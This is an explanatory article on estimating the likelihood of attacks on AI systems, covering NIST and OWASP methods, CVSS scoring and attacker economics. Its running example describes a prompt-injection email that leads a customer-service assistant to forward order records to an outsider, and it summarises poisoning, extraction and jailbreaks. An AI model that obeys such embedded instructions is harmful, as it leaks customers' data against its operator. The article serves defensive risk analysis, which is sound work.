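# Likelihood, Exploitability and Attacker Motivation in Risk Assessment for AI Systems

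## How security risk assessment works and what machine learning changes

A security risk assessment is a structured estimate of how likely an attack on a system is and how much harm it would do. Organisations use it to decide which weaknesses to deal with first, since they can rarely deal with them all. Most of the weaknesses that security teams handle are mistakes in a particular program, which its developer usually fixes by releasing a corrected version. Machine learning systems, whose behaviour comes from patterns in data instead of rules that a programmer wrote, contain such mistakes too, but they also have weaknesses that come from the learning itself. Many of these have no known complete fix, which disrupts the usual way of telling a serious risk from a minor one.

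### The basic terms

Suppose a company connects a language model (a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce more text) to its customer-service mailbox. The assistant reads each incoming email, looks up the customer's orders, drafts a reply for staff and can forward messages. Customers use it only by emailing the address, without logging in.

An *asset* is anything the company values and could lose, including its customer records and its reputation. A *threat source* is a person, group or state that might attack, such as a fraudster who wants order histories to make scam calls more convincing. A *vulnerability* is a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a security policy, whether or not the policy is written down. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) takes this definition from the CERT Coordination Center,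 a US body that handles reports of security flaws. The company's policy is that customer records stay inside the company. Its assistant is vulnerable because the model cannot reliably separate text to process from instructions to follow.

An *exploit* is a concrete means of using the vulnerability, such as an email containing an instruction for the assistant to forward the last twenty order confirmations to an outside address. *Impact* is the harm done if the exploit works. *Likelihood* is the probability that someone tries the exploit and it works within a stated period, and *risk* combines likelihood with impact. The period matters because a one-in-ten chance per week calls for a very different response from a one-in-ten chance per decade.

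### The NIST procedure

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012) for federal agencies, but any organisation may use it. The guide has four steps: prepare, conduct the assessment, communicate the results and keep them current. Assessors estimate risk in the second step, which NIST divides into six tasks.

The assessor first identifies threat sources and, for attackers, rates their capability, their intent and how closely they are targeting the organisation. Next, the assessor identifies threat events, which are the things those sources might do. NIST grades each event by the evidence for it, from "confirmed" (the organisation has seen it happen) through "expected" (its peers have seen it) down to "possible" (a somewhat credible source has described it). Third, the assessor lists vulnerabilities and what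 NIST calls predisposing conditions, which are facts about the system that make harm more or less likely once an attack starts. For example, harm is more likely if anyone in the world can write to the company's mailbox, and less likely if a machine has no network connection.

In the fourth task, the assessor estimates the chance that a source will start the event and the chance that the event, once started, will cause harm, then combines the two. According to NIST, an attacker may not attempt an attack because they know they lack the capability, do not expect to gain what they want, or have no interest in this organisation. The assessor rates impact in the fifth task and uses likelihood and impact together to determine the level of risk in the sixth. In NIST's example tables, a moderate likelihood of attempt and a very high likelihood of harm give a high overall likelihood, which combines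 with high impact to give a high risk.

The likelihood of an attack is harder to rate than that of an accident, and NIST's scales reflect this. NIST rates errors and natural disasters by frequency, so "very high" means more than 100 times a year and "low" means less than once a year but more than once every ten years. It rates attacks only in words, from "highly unlikely" to "almost certain". NIST also notes that for sophisticated, persistent attackers, some organisations assume an attack is certain to happen eventually, while others assume that an event nobody has observed is unlikely. These two assumptions lead to opposite ratings for a new kind of AI attack.

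### Attempt and success

If the estimates are probabilities, the rule for combining them is exact:

P(attempt and success) = P(attempt) × P(success given attempt)

Both terms refer to the same period, and "success" means that the attack causes harm. If the hidden instruction works on the model but the mail server blocks the outgoing message, the records are safe, so the attack has failed.

Ranking attacks only by how likely they are to be tried, or only by how likely they are to succeed if tried, can put them in the wrong order. Suppose an attack on the assistant's training data would work 80% of the time, but there is only a 2% chance that anyone tries it this year. Its overall likelihood is 1.6%. A crude instruction in a single email would work only 10% of the time, but there is a 90% chance that someone sends one, so its overall likelihood is 9%. Ranking by success alone would put the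 training-data attack first by eight to one, even though the email is more than five times as likely to cause harm. Ranking by attempts alone can also mislead, because an absence of attempts is no evidence that an attack would fail.

There is a further trap in the word "attempt". Security tests often report an attack success rate, the share of tries that worked, but an attacker with an email account need not stop at one. If each email works 10% of the time and the tries are independent, twenty emails give a chance of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, that at least one gets through. The overall likelihood in the example then rises from 9% to 79%. (Independence is generous to the attacker, since a model that ignores one wording may ignore twenty similar ones. A company that blocks the sender after the third email changes the sum as well.)

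The two terms are also linked. A published exploit can raise the likelihood of an attempt as well as the likelihood of success, because an attacker who reads that a method is cheap and reliable has more reason to try it. The formula allows for this because its second term is conditional on the attempt, but an assessor who estimates the terms separately and never revisits the first will miss the effect.

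NIST's likelihoods are scores based on evidence and judgement, and it lets each organisation decide how to combine them according to its attitude to risk, rather than telling it to multiply them. The options include taking the larger score, the smaller score or a weighted average, or using only one of the two. Using only the score for an attack being attempted assumes that every attempt succeeds. Using only the score for an attempt succeeding assumes that every attack that could succeed will be tried, and people make this assumption when they enter a laboratory success rate in a list of risks as a likelihood. Taking the larger score is hard to defend as probability, because two events can't be more likely to happen together than the less likely one is alone. It makes sense only as deliberate caution and should be labelled as such.

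### The attacks and the access they need

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's taxonomy of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. The taxonomy classifies attackers partly by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its internal parameters, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, and many real cases fall between the two.

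*Evasion* means crafting an input that a trained model gets wrong, such as a scam message worded to get past a spam filter. The attacker must be able to submit inputs to the model. Knowing the model's internals helps, but querying it can be enough. An attacker can also develop the input on a substitute model and then use it on the target, because the same input often fools different models.

*Data poisoning* means altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. The attacker needs control over some of that data but may not have to break in to get it. Much training text comes from public websites, and if the company retrains its assistant on old customer emails, any customer can add to the training data by sending an email.

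*Model extraction* means copying a model's abilities or parameters by querying it. The attacker must be able to send enough queries and see the answers. Vassilev and colleagues point out that extraction is often a step towards other attacks, which the attacker can plan using white-box knowledge of the copy.

*Prompt injection* places instructions in text that a language model reads, so that it acts against its user or operator. It works because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. In the direct form, the attacker types to the model. In the indirect form, the attacker only needs to control something the model will read later, which for the mailbox assistant is a single email. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks on this kind of assistant, including one that forwards a user's emails to the attacker and one that tells the model to send the malicious message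 to everyone in the contact list.

A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model give output its developer trained it to refuse. Using one normally requires an ordinary user's access. A staff member could type one into the assistant, and an outsider could put one in an email as part of an indirect injection.

Access therefore depends on the deployment as much as on the attack. A stranger can immediately inject instructions into the mailbox assistant but would struggle to extract its model, because staff read the drafts first and replies arrive slowly, if at all.

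### Where a vulnerability sits

Ordinary computer security is still necessary, because the assistant also runs on servers, libraries and mail software, which can all have faults unrelated to machine learning. Spring and colleagues sort vulnerabilities into four levels, and the level largely determines who can fix the problem.

A *configuration* vulnerability lies in how someone set up a particular system. If an administrator gives the assistant permission to read every mailbox in the company when it needs only one, the software is sound and the administrator can correct the setting. An *implementation* vulnerability is a fault in a product's code. Spring and colleagues give the example of a memory error in TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library. That fault has a CVE, a public identifier for one known vulnerability in a product. The existing practice of finding the affected versions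 and updating them works well for it.

A *protocol* vulnerability is a flaw in an agreed way for devices to exchange information, such as the Transport Layer Security standard that encrypts web traffic. Every product that follows the protocol has the flaw, and the standards body has to change the design to fix it. An *algorithm-level* vulnerability is a flaw in a mathematical method that protocols and products build on. Before machine learning, the term mostly meant broken cryptography, and such cases had become rare. Spring and colleagues suggest that the last one in traditional computing was probably in 2008, when practical attacks broke MD5, a method of fingerprinting files.

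With machine learning, vulnerabilities can again lie in an algorithm itself. The CERT Coordination Center has published a note on classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. An attacker can make such a classifier give wrong answers of the attacker's choosing. Many algorithms have known pitfalls, but Spring and colleagues contrast gradient descent with floating-point arithmetic, the way computers handle decimals. Floating-point errors can cause security holes, but programmers know how to use the arithmetic safely, so the fault lies in each product that fails to do so. Spring and colleagues knew of no secure way to train a model by gradient descent, so the fault lies in the method and everything that relies on it, and there is no vendor who could issue a fix.

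They were writing in 2020, and defences have improved since. Vassilev and colleagues single out adversarial training, in which developers add hostile examples with the right answers to the training data, and randomised smoothing, which can guarantee some predictions against changes below a certain size. Both have drawbacks, including lower accuracy on normal inputs, and neither removes the weakness. Defences for language models have a similar limit. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. An attacker could therefore still find such a prompt after training that makes the behaviour rarer without eliminating it.

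An attack may need weaknesses at more than one level. The malicious email works on the assistant because of how language models process text, but it leaks records only because someone allowed the assistant to send mail outside the company. The company cannot change how the model processes text, but it can remove that permission in an afternoon. This is a good reason to follow NIST's advice and assess whole scenarios, in which one weakness exposes another, instead of pairing each threat with a single flaw.

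### When nearly every system has the weakness

For an ordinary bug, the likelihood of success splits into two parts:

P(success given attempt) = P(bug present) × P(success given attempt and bug present)

This assumes that the attack fails without the bug and that attackers do not know in advance which systems have it. A version check usually shows whether a system has the bug, and an update reduces the probability that it does to zero. Much of everyday vulnerability management consists of this check and update, which separate the systems that need attention from those that do not.

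An algorithm-level vulnerability is almost certain to be present in every system that uses the method, before and after any update. The weakness in the mailbox assistant would also turn up in a competitor's assistant and in a tool that summarises the canteen menu. NIST's severity scale reserves its top rating for flaws that are exposed, exploitable and potentially severe in effect, with no remedy planned or known. A great many AI deployments could have such a flaw, so the scale does not help to separate high-stakes systems by harm or remedy.

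Systems still differ in who would want to attack them, what access those attackers have, how much effort a successful attack takes and how much harm it would do. NIST's example tables show how much attacker motivation can matter. In the table below, only the likelihood of an attempt changes. The likelihood of success stays at "very high" and the impact at "high", as for an exposed model with an unpatched weakness and access to valuable records.

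| Likelihood of attempt | Overall likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Low | Low |
| Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Moderate | High | High |
| High | Very high | High |
| Very high | Very high | High |

The same flaw with the same consequences can be a low or high risk, depending on how likely anyone is to try to exploit it. Risk also depends on how much effort an attack takes. If the likelihood of attempt is high, a defence that cuts the likelihood of success from "very high" to "low" reduces the risk from high to moderate, even though the flaw remains. Vassilev and colleagues defend testing before release on similar grounds, arguing that it cannot prove a model safe but can close off enough routes that an attack takes more effort than a would-be attacker is willing or able to make.

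They deliberately leave open how an organisation should turn their catalogue of attacks into decisions. The decision is easy for the mailbox assistant and the canteen tool. A fraudster can profit from customer records, can reach the assistant with a free email account and can keep trying at almost no cost. The canteen tool reads a file that only the kitchen can edit, and it holds nothing to steal. Most real systems fall between these two, so the assessor needs to estimate motive and effort.

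## Attacker motivation and how it enters the likelihood

Motivation affects risk mainly by changing the likelihood that someone attempts an attack. Assessors cannot measure motivation directly, so they either score it on a scale or work out what an attacker could gain.

### Turning motive into a score

NIST provides three scales for rating an attacker, each running from 0 to 10. *Capability* covers expertise, resources and opportunity. *Intent* covers what the attacker is trying to do and how much they care about detection. *Targeting* covers how closely they are pursuing this organisation, from attackers who may have no particular organisation in mind to those who use reconnaissance to persistently target specific systems, employees or suppliers. The assessor scores each threat source separately, which distinguishes a skilled attacker with no interest in the organisation from an eager one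 with no skill.

NIST's intent scale measures how much harm an attacker wants to do more than how strongly they want to do it. The lowest level, scored 0, describes someone who wants to disrupt or deface the organisation's systems and is not worried about being detected. The highest describes someone who wants to destroy a core part of the organisation's work. There is no level for a person who could attack but doesn't want to. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, defines intent as the outcomes an attacker seeks, the consequences they want to avoid and how strongly they want both. NIST's scale covers the outcomes and the fear of detection but not the strength of the desire, which most directly affects whether anyone tries to attack.

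The fraudster from the mailbox example would score about 2 on each scale, since they have modest means, want sensitive information, do not worry about detection and will take whichever company responds. A foreign intelligence service planning a long, quiet presence in the company's network would score 8 or more on all three. Yet the fraudster is far more likely to attempt an attack this year. NIST gives no formula for turning the three scores into a likelihood of attempt, and this example suggests a simple one would be misleading.

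OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, gives a formula for likelihood. Its Risk Rating Methodology scores eight factors from 0 to 9. Four cover the attackers' skill, their motive, the access and resources they would need, and the size of the group. The other four cover how easy the vulnerability is to discover, how easy it is to exploit, how widely it is known, and how likely the defender is to detect an exploit. Motive scores 1 for little or no reward, 4 for a possible reward and 9 for a high one. The assessor picks the most threatening group of attackers and averages the eight scores. A mean below 3 is "low", 3 to just under 6 is "medium", and 6 or above is "high". OWASP's worked example scores 4.375, which is medium.

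Suppose the company puts its canteen tool on the public web, with no login and no logging. Anyone can reach it, prompt injection is public knowledge, and automated tools for it exist. An assessor who imagines a skilled attacker could therefore give seven of the eight factors a 9. Motive gets a 1, because the tool holds nothing an attacker would want. The mean is (7 × 9 + 1) / 8 = 8, which is well within the "high" range.

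An average lets high scores on some factors make up for a low score on another, but ease of attack cannot make up for an attacker's lack of interest. Changing the motive score from 1 to 9 raises the mean by only one point. The rating bands are three points wide, so motive affects the rating only when the other scores put the mean near a boundary. OWASP lets users give some factors more weight, but for the canteen tool, motive would need more than 4 times the weight of each other factor to lower the rating to medium, and more than 21 times to lower it to low.

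Multiplying probabilities avoids this. If there is a 1% chance that anyone attacks the canteen tool this year, and a 95% chance that an attempt works, the overall likelihood is just under 1%, even though the attack is easy. This only works if the numbers are probabilities. If all eight OWASP scores were a middling 5, dividing each by 9 and multiplying the results would give less than 1%, which is no more sensible than the 8.

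A University of Oslo (2021) lecture on rating scales uses OWASP's calculation as its example of one that needs empirical support, because arithmetic on such scores may have no defined meaning. OWASP suggests adjusting the scores until they match the ratings of a team of experts. That would make the method reproduce the experts' opinions without testing whether the experts are right. (OWASP's page opens with a disclaimer that points readers to more mature methods, including NIST's.)

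Some methods, such as car-industry ratings, leave motive out. The ranking in OWASP's *Top 10 2017 Note About Risks* (2017), which accompanies its list of common web weaknesses, also leaves out how likely an attacker is, and OWASP tells organisations to assess that themselves. Leaving motive out is at least transparent, whereas a method that includes it but gives it an eighth of the weight can leave readers thinking the assessor has dealt with it.

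### What attackers of machine learning want

*Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin et al., 2020) lists the motives an assessor should consider: financial gain, industrial espionage and competitive advantage, sabotage of critical infrastructure, personal revenge, outrage and fame. The attackers it covers range from hobbyists with few resources, through committed activists and organised criminals, to state-sponsored groups with almost unlimited means.

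Different motives favour different attacks. Someone after money will often choose evasion, because it pays each time a false insurance claim or disguised malware gets past a classifier. The fraudster doesn't need to change the model and wants to avoid drawing attention to it. A competitor has more use for extraction, which could save much of the cost of developing a model, and AI developers have reported campaigns of this kind. A saboteur gains most from poisoning, since one set of corrupted data can degrade the model for everyone who uses it. Breier and colleagues point out that an attacker might try to lower a model's accuracy without anyone noticing, which would suit a saboteur who wants the damage to last. People who want fame or want to embarrass the developer can do so by jailbreaking the model and sharing a screenshot.

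These matches are only tendencies. A fraudster might also poison the training data to plant a trojan, a hidden trigger that makes the model give a chosen wrong answer later. But asking who would gain can rule out some attacks. If the mailbox assistant runs on an unmodified model that anyone can download, a competitor gains nothing by extracting it, however easy that would be.

Methods designed for machine learning tend to describe attackers without estimating how many would attempt an attack. Breier and colleagues ask about motive, but the inputs to their scoring method are the importance of the task and the assets and the quality of the protection around them. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) defines its threat model by the attacker's access and knowledge. It distinguishes eleven kinds of access, from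 control of the whole training process to the ability to alter what a camera captures. This detail helps to show whether an attack is possible, but an assessor still needs a way to judge whether an attacker would find it worthwhile.

### When an attack is worth trying

The simplest economic model treats the attacker as someone weighing up a business venture:

Expected profit = P(success) × gain − cost − P(caught) × penalty

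The attacker goes ahead if the expected profit is positive and higher than they could get by doing something else. An activist's satisfaction or a state's military advantage also counts as gain, although it is much harder to quantify.

Suppose a fraudster values the company's customer records at €1,000, has a 20% chance of getting them and would spend €50 on the attempt. Leaving punishment aside, the expected profit is 0.2 × €1,000 − €50 = €150, so the attack is worth trying. If the company then sets the assistant to answer only people who have placed an order, the fraudster has to buy something first, which raises the cost to €300. The expected profit falls to €200 − €300 = −€100, and a fraudster who does this calculation gives up. The attack would still work 20% of the time, so a test that measured only the success rate would show no benefit from the defence.

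The risk of punishment lowers an attacker's expected profit, just as costs do. A 1% chance of a €5,000 penalty would take off another €50. In practice the chance is often much smaller. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2019) cites figures from the FBI's internet crime centre, which received nearly 299,000 complaints in 2016, investigated 73 and prosecuted two. With odds like these, even a severe penalty adds little to the expected cost of most attacks.

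The likelihood of an attack depends on the fraudster's alternatives as much as on its profit. Suppose the fraudster could also telephone the company's staff and pretend to be a customer, with an expected profit of €120. The email attack, at €150, is the better choice. If a defence halves the email attack's chance of success, its expected profit falls to €50. That is still positive, but the phone call is now more profitable, so the fraudster switches to it. NIST calls this "threat shifting". The email risk has fallen, but the company may lose the same records by another route, and an assessor who looks only at the assistant will overstate the benefit of the defence. If the fraudster moves to a different company, the first company is safer, but the risk to the public may not have fallen.

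The model also shows why shared weaknesses in AI systems attract attackers. A fraudster who spends €300 developing a malicious prompt can send it to a hundred companies that use similar assistants. If sending it costs almost nothing and it works on a fifth of them, the expected gain is €20,000. Making the prompt harder to develop will not deter this attacker unless the development cost rises enormously, but requiring a purchase from each company might, because the attacker would have to pay a hundred times. The same reasoning suggests that attackers will choose the cheapest method that pays, which fits the finding that recorded attackers prefer simple methods.

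### Attackers who watch the defence

If attackers decide in this way, the likelihood of attempt depends on the defence, and an assessor cannot estimate it once and then treat it as fixed. Researchers in counter-terrorism have argued about this problem for years. The US Department of Homeland Security based much of its analysis on the formula

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

in which threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds if tried and consequence is the resulting harm. This is the likelihood formula from the previous section, multiplied by impact.

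The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox set out the main objections to the formula in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008). He argues that it does not account for correlations between its factors, that its results do not show how best to divide a defence budget, and that its inputs are subjective and ambiguous. To see the effect of correlation, suppose half of a company's AI systems are well defended, so that attacks on them work 10% of the time, and half are weak, so that attacks work 90% of the time. Attackers target all of the weak systems and none of the strong ones. The average chance of an attack is 50%, and the average chance that an attack would work is also 50%, so multiplying the two gives 25%. The true share of systems that suffer a successful attack is 45%.

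Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, add that attackers may respond to the risk assessment itself. In one of their examples, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker knows the ranking and avoids the top two, which the defender has probably prepared for, and the bottom two, which look unlikely to work. The attacker chooses the middle one, so the attacks the experts ranked most likely never happen. In another example, an attacker with no idea what will work tries whatever the defender's assessment rates as most likely to succeed, so the experts' prediction would come true even if they had ranked the attacks at random.

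Keeping the assessment secret does not solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker choosing between two plans that would each kill a million people if they succeeded. Plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B has a 60% chance. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting the deaths from a successful attack of that kind to 100,000, or partly against both, cutting them to 200,000 in either case. The obvious prediction is that the attacker will choose B, so the defender should protect heavily against B.

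That advice is right if the attacker has to guess. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't, there is a 40% chance that they attempt A. Defending only against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the defence saves 576,000. The table gives the expected deaths for each choice of defence, including a case in which the attacker can test both plans and attacks only if one of them will work.

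| Defence | Attacker cannot test | Attacker can test B | Attacker can test both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy protection against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Heavy protection against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Partial protection against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Attackers can often test an attack on an AI system with little effort. Someone planning an injection attack by email can privately try hundreds of wordings on a similar model and send only the ones that work. If the target is close enough to the practice model, those emails may succeed far more often than the average wording tested. A company that uses the average from its own tests will then underestimate the likelihood of success given an attempt.

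Good information can also deter attackers. In Brown and Cox's example, there is a 28% chance that neither of the attacker's two plans will work, and an attacker who can test both will then not attack. They conclude that defenders can sometimes reduce a threat by revealing credible information about their defences. A company might do the same by truthfully announcing that its assistant can no longer forward messages.

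The US National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) takes a similar view of the formula. It accepts threat, vulnerability and consequence as a sensible way to break risk down, but calls their product "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism. It accepts the same calculation for floods and earthquakes, where analysts can check their models against long records of past events. Unlike natural hazards, terrorists can look for weak points in defences before they act.

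None of this makes the product rule wrong as probability, provided both terms describe the same attacker facing the same defence. As *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) points out, the defender has to make the probability of an attack conditional on their own actions. For a defence *d*, this means

Likelihood under *d* = P(attempt | *d*) × P(success | attempt, *d*)

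The National Research Council agrees that such conditional estimates can capture the dependence in principle, but warns that multiplication alone cannot represent how each choice affects the other factors. The assessment therefore needs a new probability of attempt for every defence under consideration.

### Modelling the attacker's choice

*Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) proposes a way to estimate the probability of an attack by modelling the attacker's decision. The defender assigns probability distributions to everything they don't know about the attacker, such as goals, resources and beliefs. For a given defence, a computer draws many possible attackers from these distributions and finds each one's best option. The share of simulated attackers who choose an attack is the estimated probability of that attack. The defender repeats the procedure for each defence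 before choosing between them.

In the fraudster example, suppose the company does not know what its records are worth to a fraudster, but thinks any value from zero to €2,000 is equally likely. With a 20% chance of success and a cost of €50, the attack pays if the records are worth more than €250, so the likelihood of an attempt is 87.5%. If a defence raises the cost to €300, the attack pays only if the records are worth more than €1,500, and the likelihood of an attempt falls to 25%. The overall likelihood therefore falls from 17.5% to 5%, although the chance of success has not changed. An assessor who left the likelihood of an attempt at 87.5% would wrongly conclude that the defence had not reduced the overall likelihood.

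Rios Insua and colleagues applied the method to a simplified version of a real case, a Spanish document-management company with 60 staff. Its only competitor might flood its website with traffic to take it offline and win over its customers, who were worth €1.5 million in expected profit over the next year. Hiring the means for each attack would cost the competitor about €800. The researchers put the chance of detection at 0.2% per attack and the average cost of getting caught at €2.43 million. The expected penalty is therefore nearly €4,900 per attack, about six times the price of the attack.

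Rios Insua and colleagues simulated the competitor's decision 1,000 times for each level of protection. With no protection, the competitor attacked every time, launching between 18 and 30 attacks. With protection that could absorb 10 gigabits of traffic per second, twice the strength of an average attack, the competitor still attacked in every run, though the number of attacks varied much more. With protection a hundred times stronger, the competitor never attacked. The competitor probably kept attacking against the 10-gigabit protection partly because the model assumes they enjoy taking risks. The case illustrates the method but does not test it, because the researchers disguised the company's data, relied on expert judgement for several inputs and did not compare the predictions with real attacks.

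Supporters of the method see it as a middle course between ordinary risk analysis and game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) argues that ordinary risk analysis cannot represent an opponent's strategy, while game theory usually assumes that both sides know each other's aims and beliefs. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, add that game theory tends to recommend expensive defences because it assumes opponents will do as much damage as they can, and many real opponents are less ruthless and less calculating.

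Adversarial risk analysis does not require a calculating attacker. Banks and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about what the attacker wants from uncertainty about how they make decisions. *Modeling Opponents in Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Banks and Rios, 2016) allows for several kinds of opponent, including one who behaves at random. For the mailbox assistant, a company might assume that some attackers consider the effort and expense of an attack while others paste in text they found online. Making an attack harder or more expensive would put off many in the first group but might have little effect on the second.

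Cox and the supporters of adversarial risk analysis agree on much. In 2008, Cox proposed that the defender predict the attacker's best response to each defence and choose accordingly. The two sides differ over how to handle what the defender cannot know. Adversarial risk analysis averages over the possibilities to produce a single probability for each attack. Brown and Cox doubt that defenders can always find a single correct figure, because it depends on what the attacker has learned. They suggest listing the probabilities consistent with what the defender knows and choosing the defence whose worst expected result is least bad. In the table above, that means partial protection against both plans, which never leads to more than 144,000 expected deaths, whereas heavy protection against B could lead to 342,000.

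Brown and Cox's approach suits a company that does not know how much testing its attackers can do, as long as it can rule out far-fetched cases that would otherwise determine the result. If the company has some evidence about its attackers, averaging makes better use of it. Either approach takes far more work than scoring OWASP's eight likelihood factors. Banks and colleagues acknowledge that all of their methods need significant effort and that the probability of each attack is the hardest input to obtain. For most AI systems, a rough version of the profit calculation, repeated for each serious defence option, would provide much of the benefit.

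### When motives are hidden or change

A more basic objection is that defenders cannot observe intent. They see attacks, and sometimes preparations for attacks, but the people with the strongest reasons to attack also have strong reasons to hide their intent. Asking experts does not solve this problem. The National Research Council found that the Department of Homeland Security's panels depended on which terrorism experts were available. It recommended that the department write down the experts' assumptions about intent and capability, record any dissent and check over time whether the assumptions were right. A company could do this for its AI systems with very little effort. For example, it could write down and date the assumption "We assume that no organised fraud group has noticed this assistant", so that a colleague can challenge it six months later.

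The profit calculation partly avoids the problem because it requires less guessing about attackers' intentions. The company may not know who wants its customer records, but it can find out what such records sell for, what the assistant has permission to do and how much an attempt would cost. The calculation works best for attackers who want money. It is of little use for assessing a former employee with a grudge, whose gain has no market price and who may already have the necessary access.

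Motives can also change faster than a company can rebuild a system. Retraining a model may take months, but the reward for attacking it can rise in an afternoon if, for example, someone gives the mailbox assistant the power to issue refunds. If that doubles the range of possible gains to between zero and €4,000, the share of fraudsters for whom the €300 attack pays rises from 25% to 62.5%, even though the model and the fraudsters are the same.

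The US Federal Emergency Management Agency faced a similar mismatch when it awarded grants for long-term protection, because its assessment of the threat could go out of date long before the defences did. For some grant programmes, it cut the weight of threat in its rankings from 0.20 to 0.10. This limits the damage from a bad guess about intent but also halves the influence of good evidence. A company can instead match the evidence to how long the decision will last. What a system can reach and what that would be worth to an attacker are reasonable grounds for choices that last for years, such as whether to connect a model to customer accounts. Reports about who is currently attacking similar companies are more useful for choices the company can reverse quickly, such as how closely staff watch the mailbox this month.

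## Scoring exploitability with CVSS and its extensions for AI

*Exploitability* is how easily someone can use a vulnerability, given the access, knowledge, effort and luck it requires. It partly determines whether an attack is worth trying. Security teams often rate it with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each vulnerability a severity from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security-incident teams, maintains CVSS for flaws in software, hardware and firmware. CVSS works less well for weaknesses that come from machine learning itself.

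### The four exploitability metrics

A CVSS base score combines exploitability with impact. In FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1*, exploitability depends on four metrics. The analyst picks a value for each, and every value has a fixed weight.

| Metric | What it covers | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Where the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
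| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker does not control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What rights the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether someone else has to do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |

(The weights for low and high privileges are larger if the attack can affect systems beyond the vulnerable one.) NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the rule for combining them:

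Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The easiest attack comes over a network, has low complexity, and needs no privileges or help from a user. Its exploitability sub-score is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.9. The hardest attack, with the lowest weight on every metric, scores about 0.1.

The malicious email to the mailbox assistant arrives over a network from someone without an account, and nobody has to click on anything because the assistant opens every message. If the analyst also rates the attack's complexity as low, it gets the maximum exploitability score of 3.9. An injection into the canteen tool gets the same score once the tool is on the public web.

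Complexity is the hardest of the four metrics to judge for an attack like this. FIRST reserves "low" for attacks where the attacker can expect repeatable success, and an email that works one time in ten hardly qualifies. "High" means that the attacker must put in some measurable effort, but according to a footnote, the amount doesn't matter. An afternoon of rewording emails and a year's work by a research team therefore get the same rating, which lowers the sub-score from 3.9 to 2.2.

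FIRST also tells analysts to assume that the attacker has already found the vulnerability and knows the target's general configuration and default defences. This assumption is reasonable for a published software bug, which anyone can look up, but it leaves out much of what makes attacks on machine learning hard or easy, such as whether the attacker needs the model's parameters and how many queries they must send.

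### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) splits attack complexity into two metrics. Attack complexity now covers only the security measures an attacker has to get around, including secrets they have to obtain. A new metric, attack requirements, covers conditions that arise from how a system runs, such as a timing problem that forces the attacker to try several times. User interaction is now scored as "none", "passive" or "active". "Passive" means the victim only has to use the system normally, as when an employee asks an AI assistant to summarise their inbox, and "active" means they must do something specific and deliberate.

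Under CVSS, a closed model's parameters would count as a secret, so an attack that needs them would have high complexity, while the same attack on a model that anyone can download could have low complexity. An injection that works only sometimes fits the new requirements metric, but that metric has only two values, "none" and "present", so it does not distinguish an attack that works one time in ten from one that works one time in a million. FIRST also says that complexity does not relate to the time or number of attempts an attacker needs.

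Version 4.0 also simplifies how CVSS accounts for actual attacks. Version 3.1 had three optional "temporal" metrics, including one for the maturity of exploit code, but they had little influence on the score. For example, a vulnerability with no known exploit kept 91% of its base score. Version 4.0 has a single *exploit maturity* metric with three values. "Attacked" means that someone has reported an attempt, successful or not, or that tools exist to make attempts easier. "Proof-of-concept" means that exploit code is public but nobody knows of any attempts or such tools. "Unreported" means that nobody knows of any public exploit code, attempts or such tools.

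FIRST describes this metric as a measure of the likelihood of attack, so it is the closest CVSS comes to a likelihood of attempt. However, it reflects what has happened to anyone, anywhere, so a bank and a canteen that use the same product get the same value unless one of them has its own threat intelligence. FIRST leaves the organisation that uses the product to set the metric. If the organisation leaves it blank, the calculation treats the vulnerability as "attacked", which in effect matches the approach of organisations that assume every attack will happen eventually.

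### Why a severity score is not a probability

The version 3.1 weights only rank vulnerabilities. They are not probabilities, even though they lie between 0 and 1 and the formula multiplies them. For the easiest possible attack, they multiply to 0.47, even when the exploit works every time and whether or not anyone would bother to use it.

Version 3.1 then adds exploitability to impact, which moves the score further from risk, because a risk calculation multiplies likelihood by impact. A flaw that would completely compromise one system and nothing beyond it scores 9.8 if it is as easy as possible to exploit, and still scores 6.0 if exploiting it requires physical access, administrator rights, difficult conditions and a cooperative victim. Between these two cases, the exploitability sub-score falls by a factor of 32, but the total falls by less than half. OWASP's likelihood score has the same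 fault because it averages eight factors.

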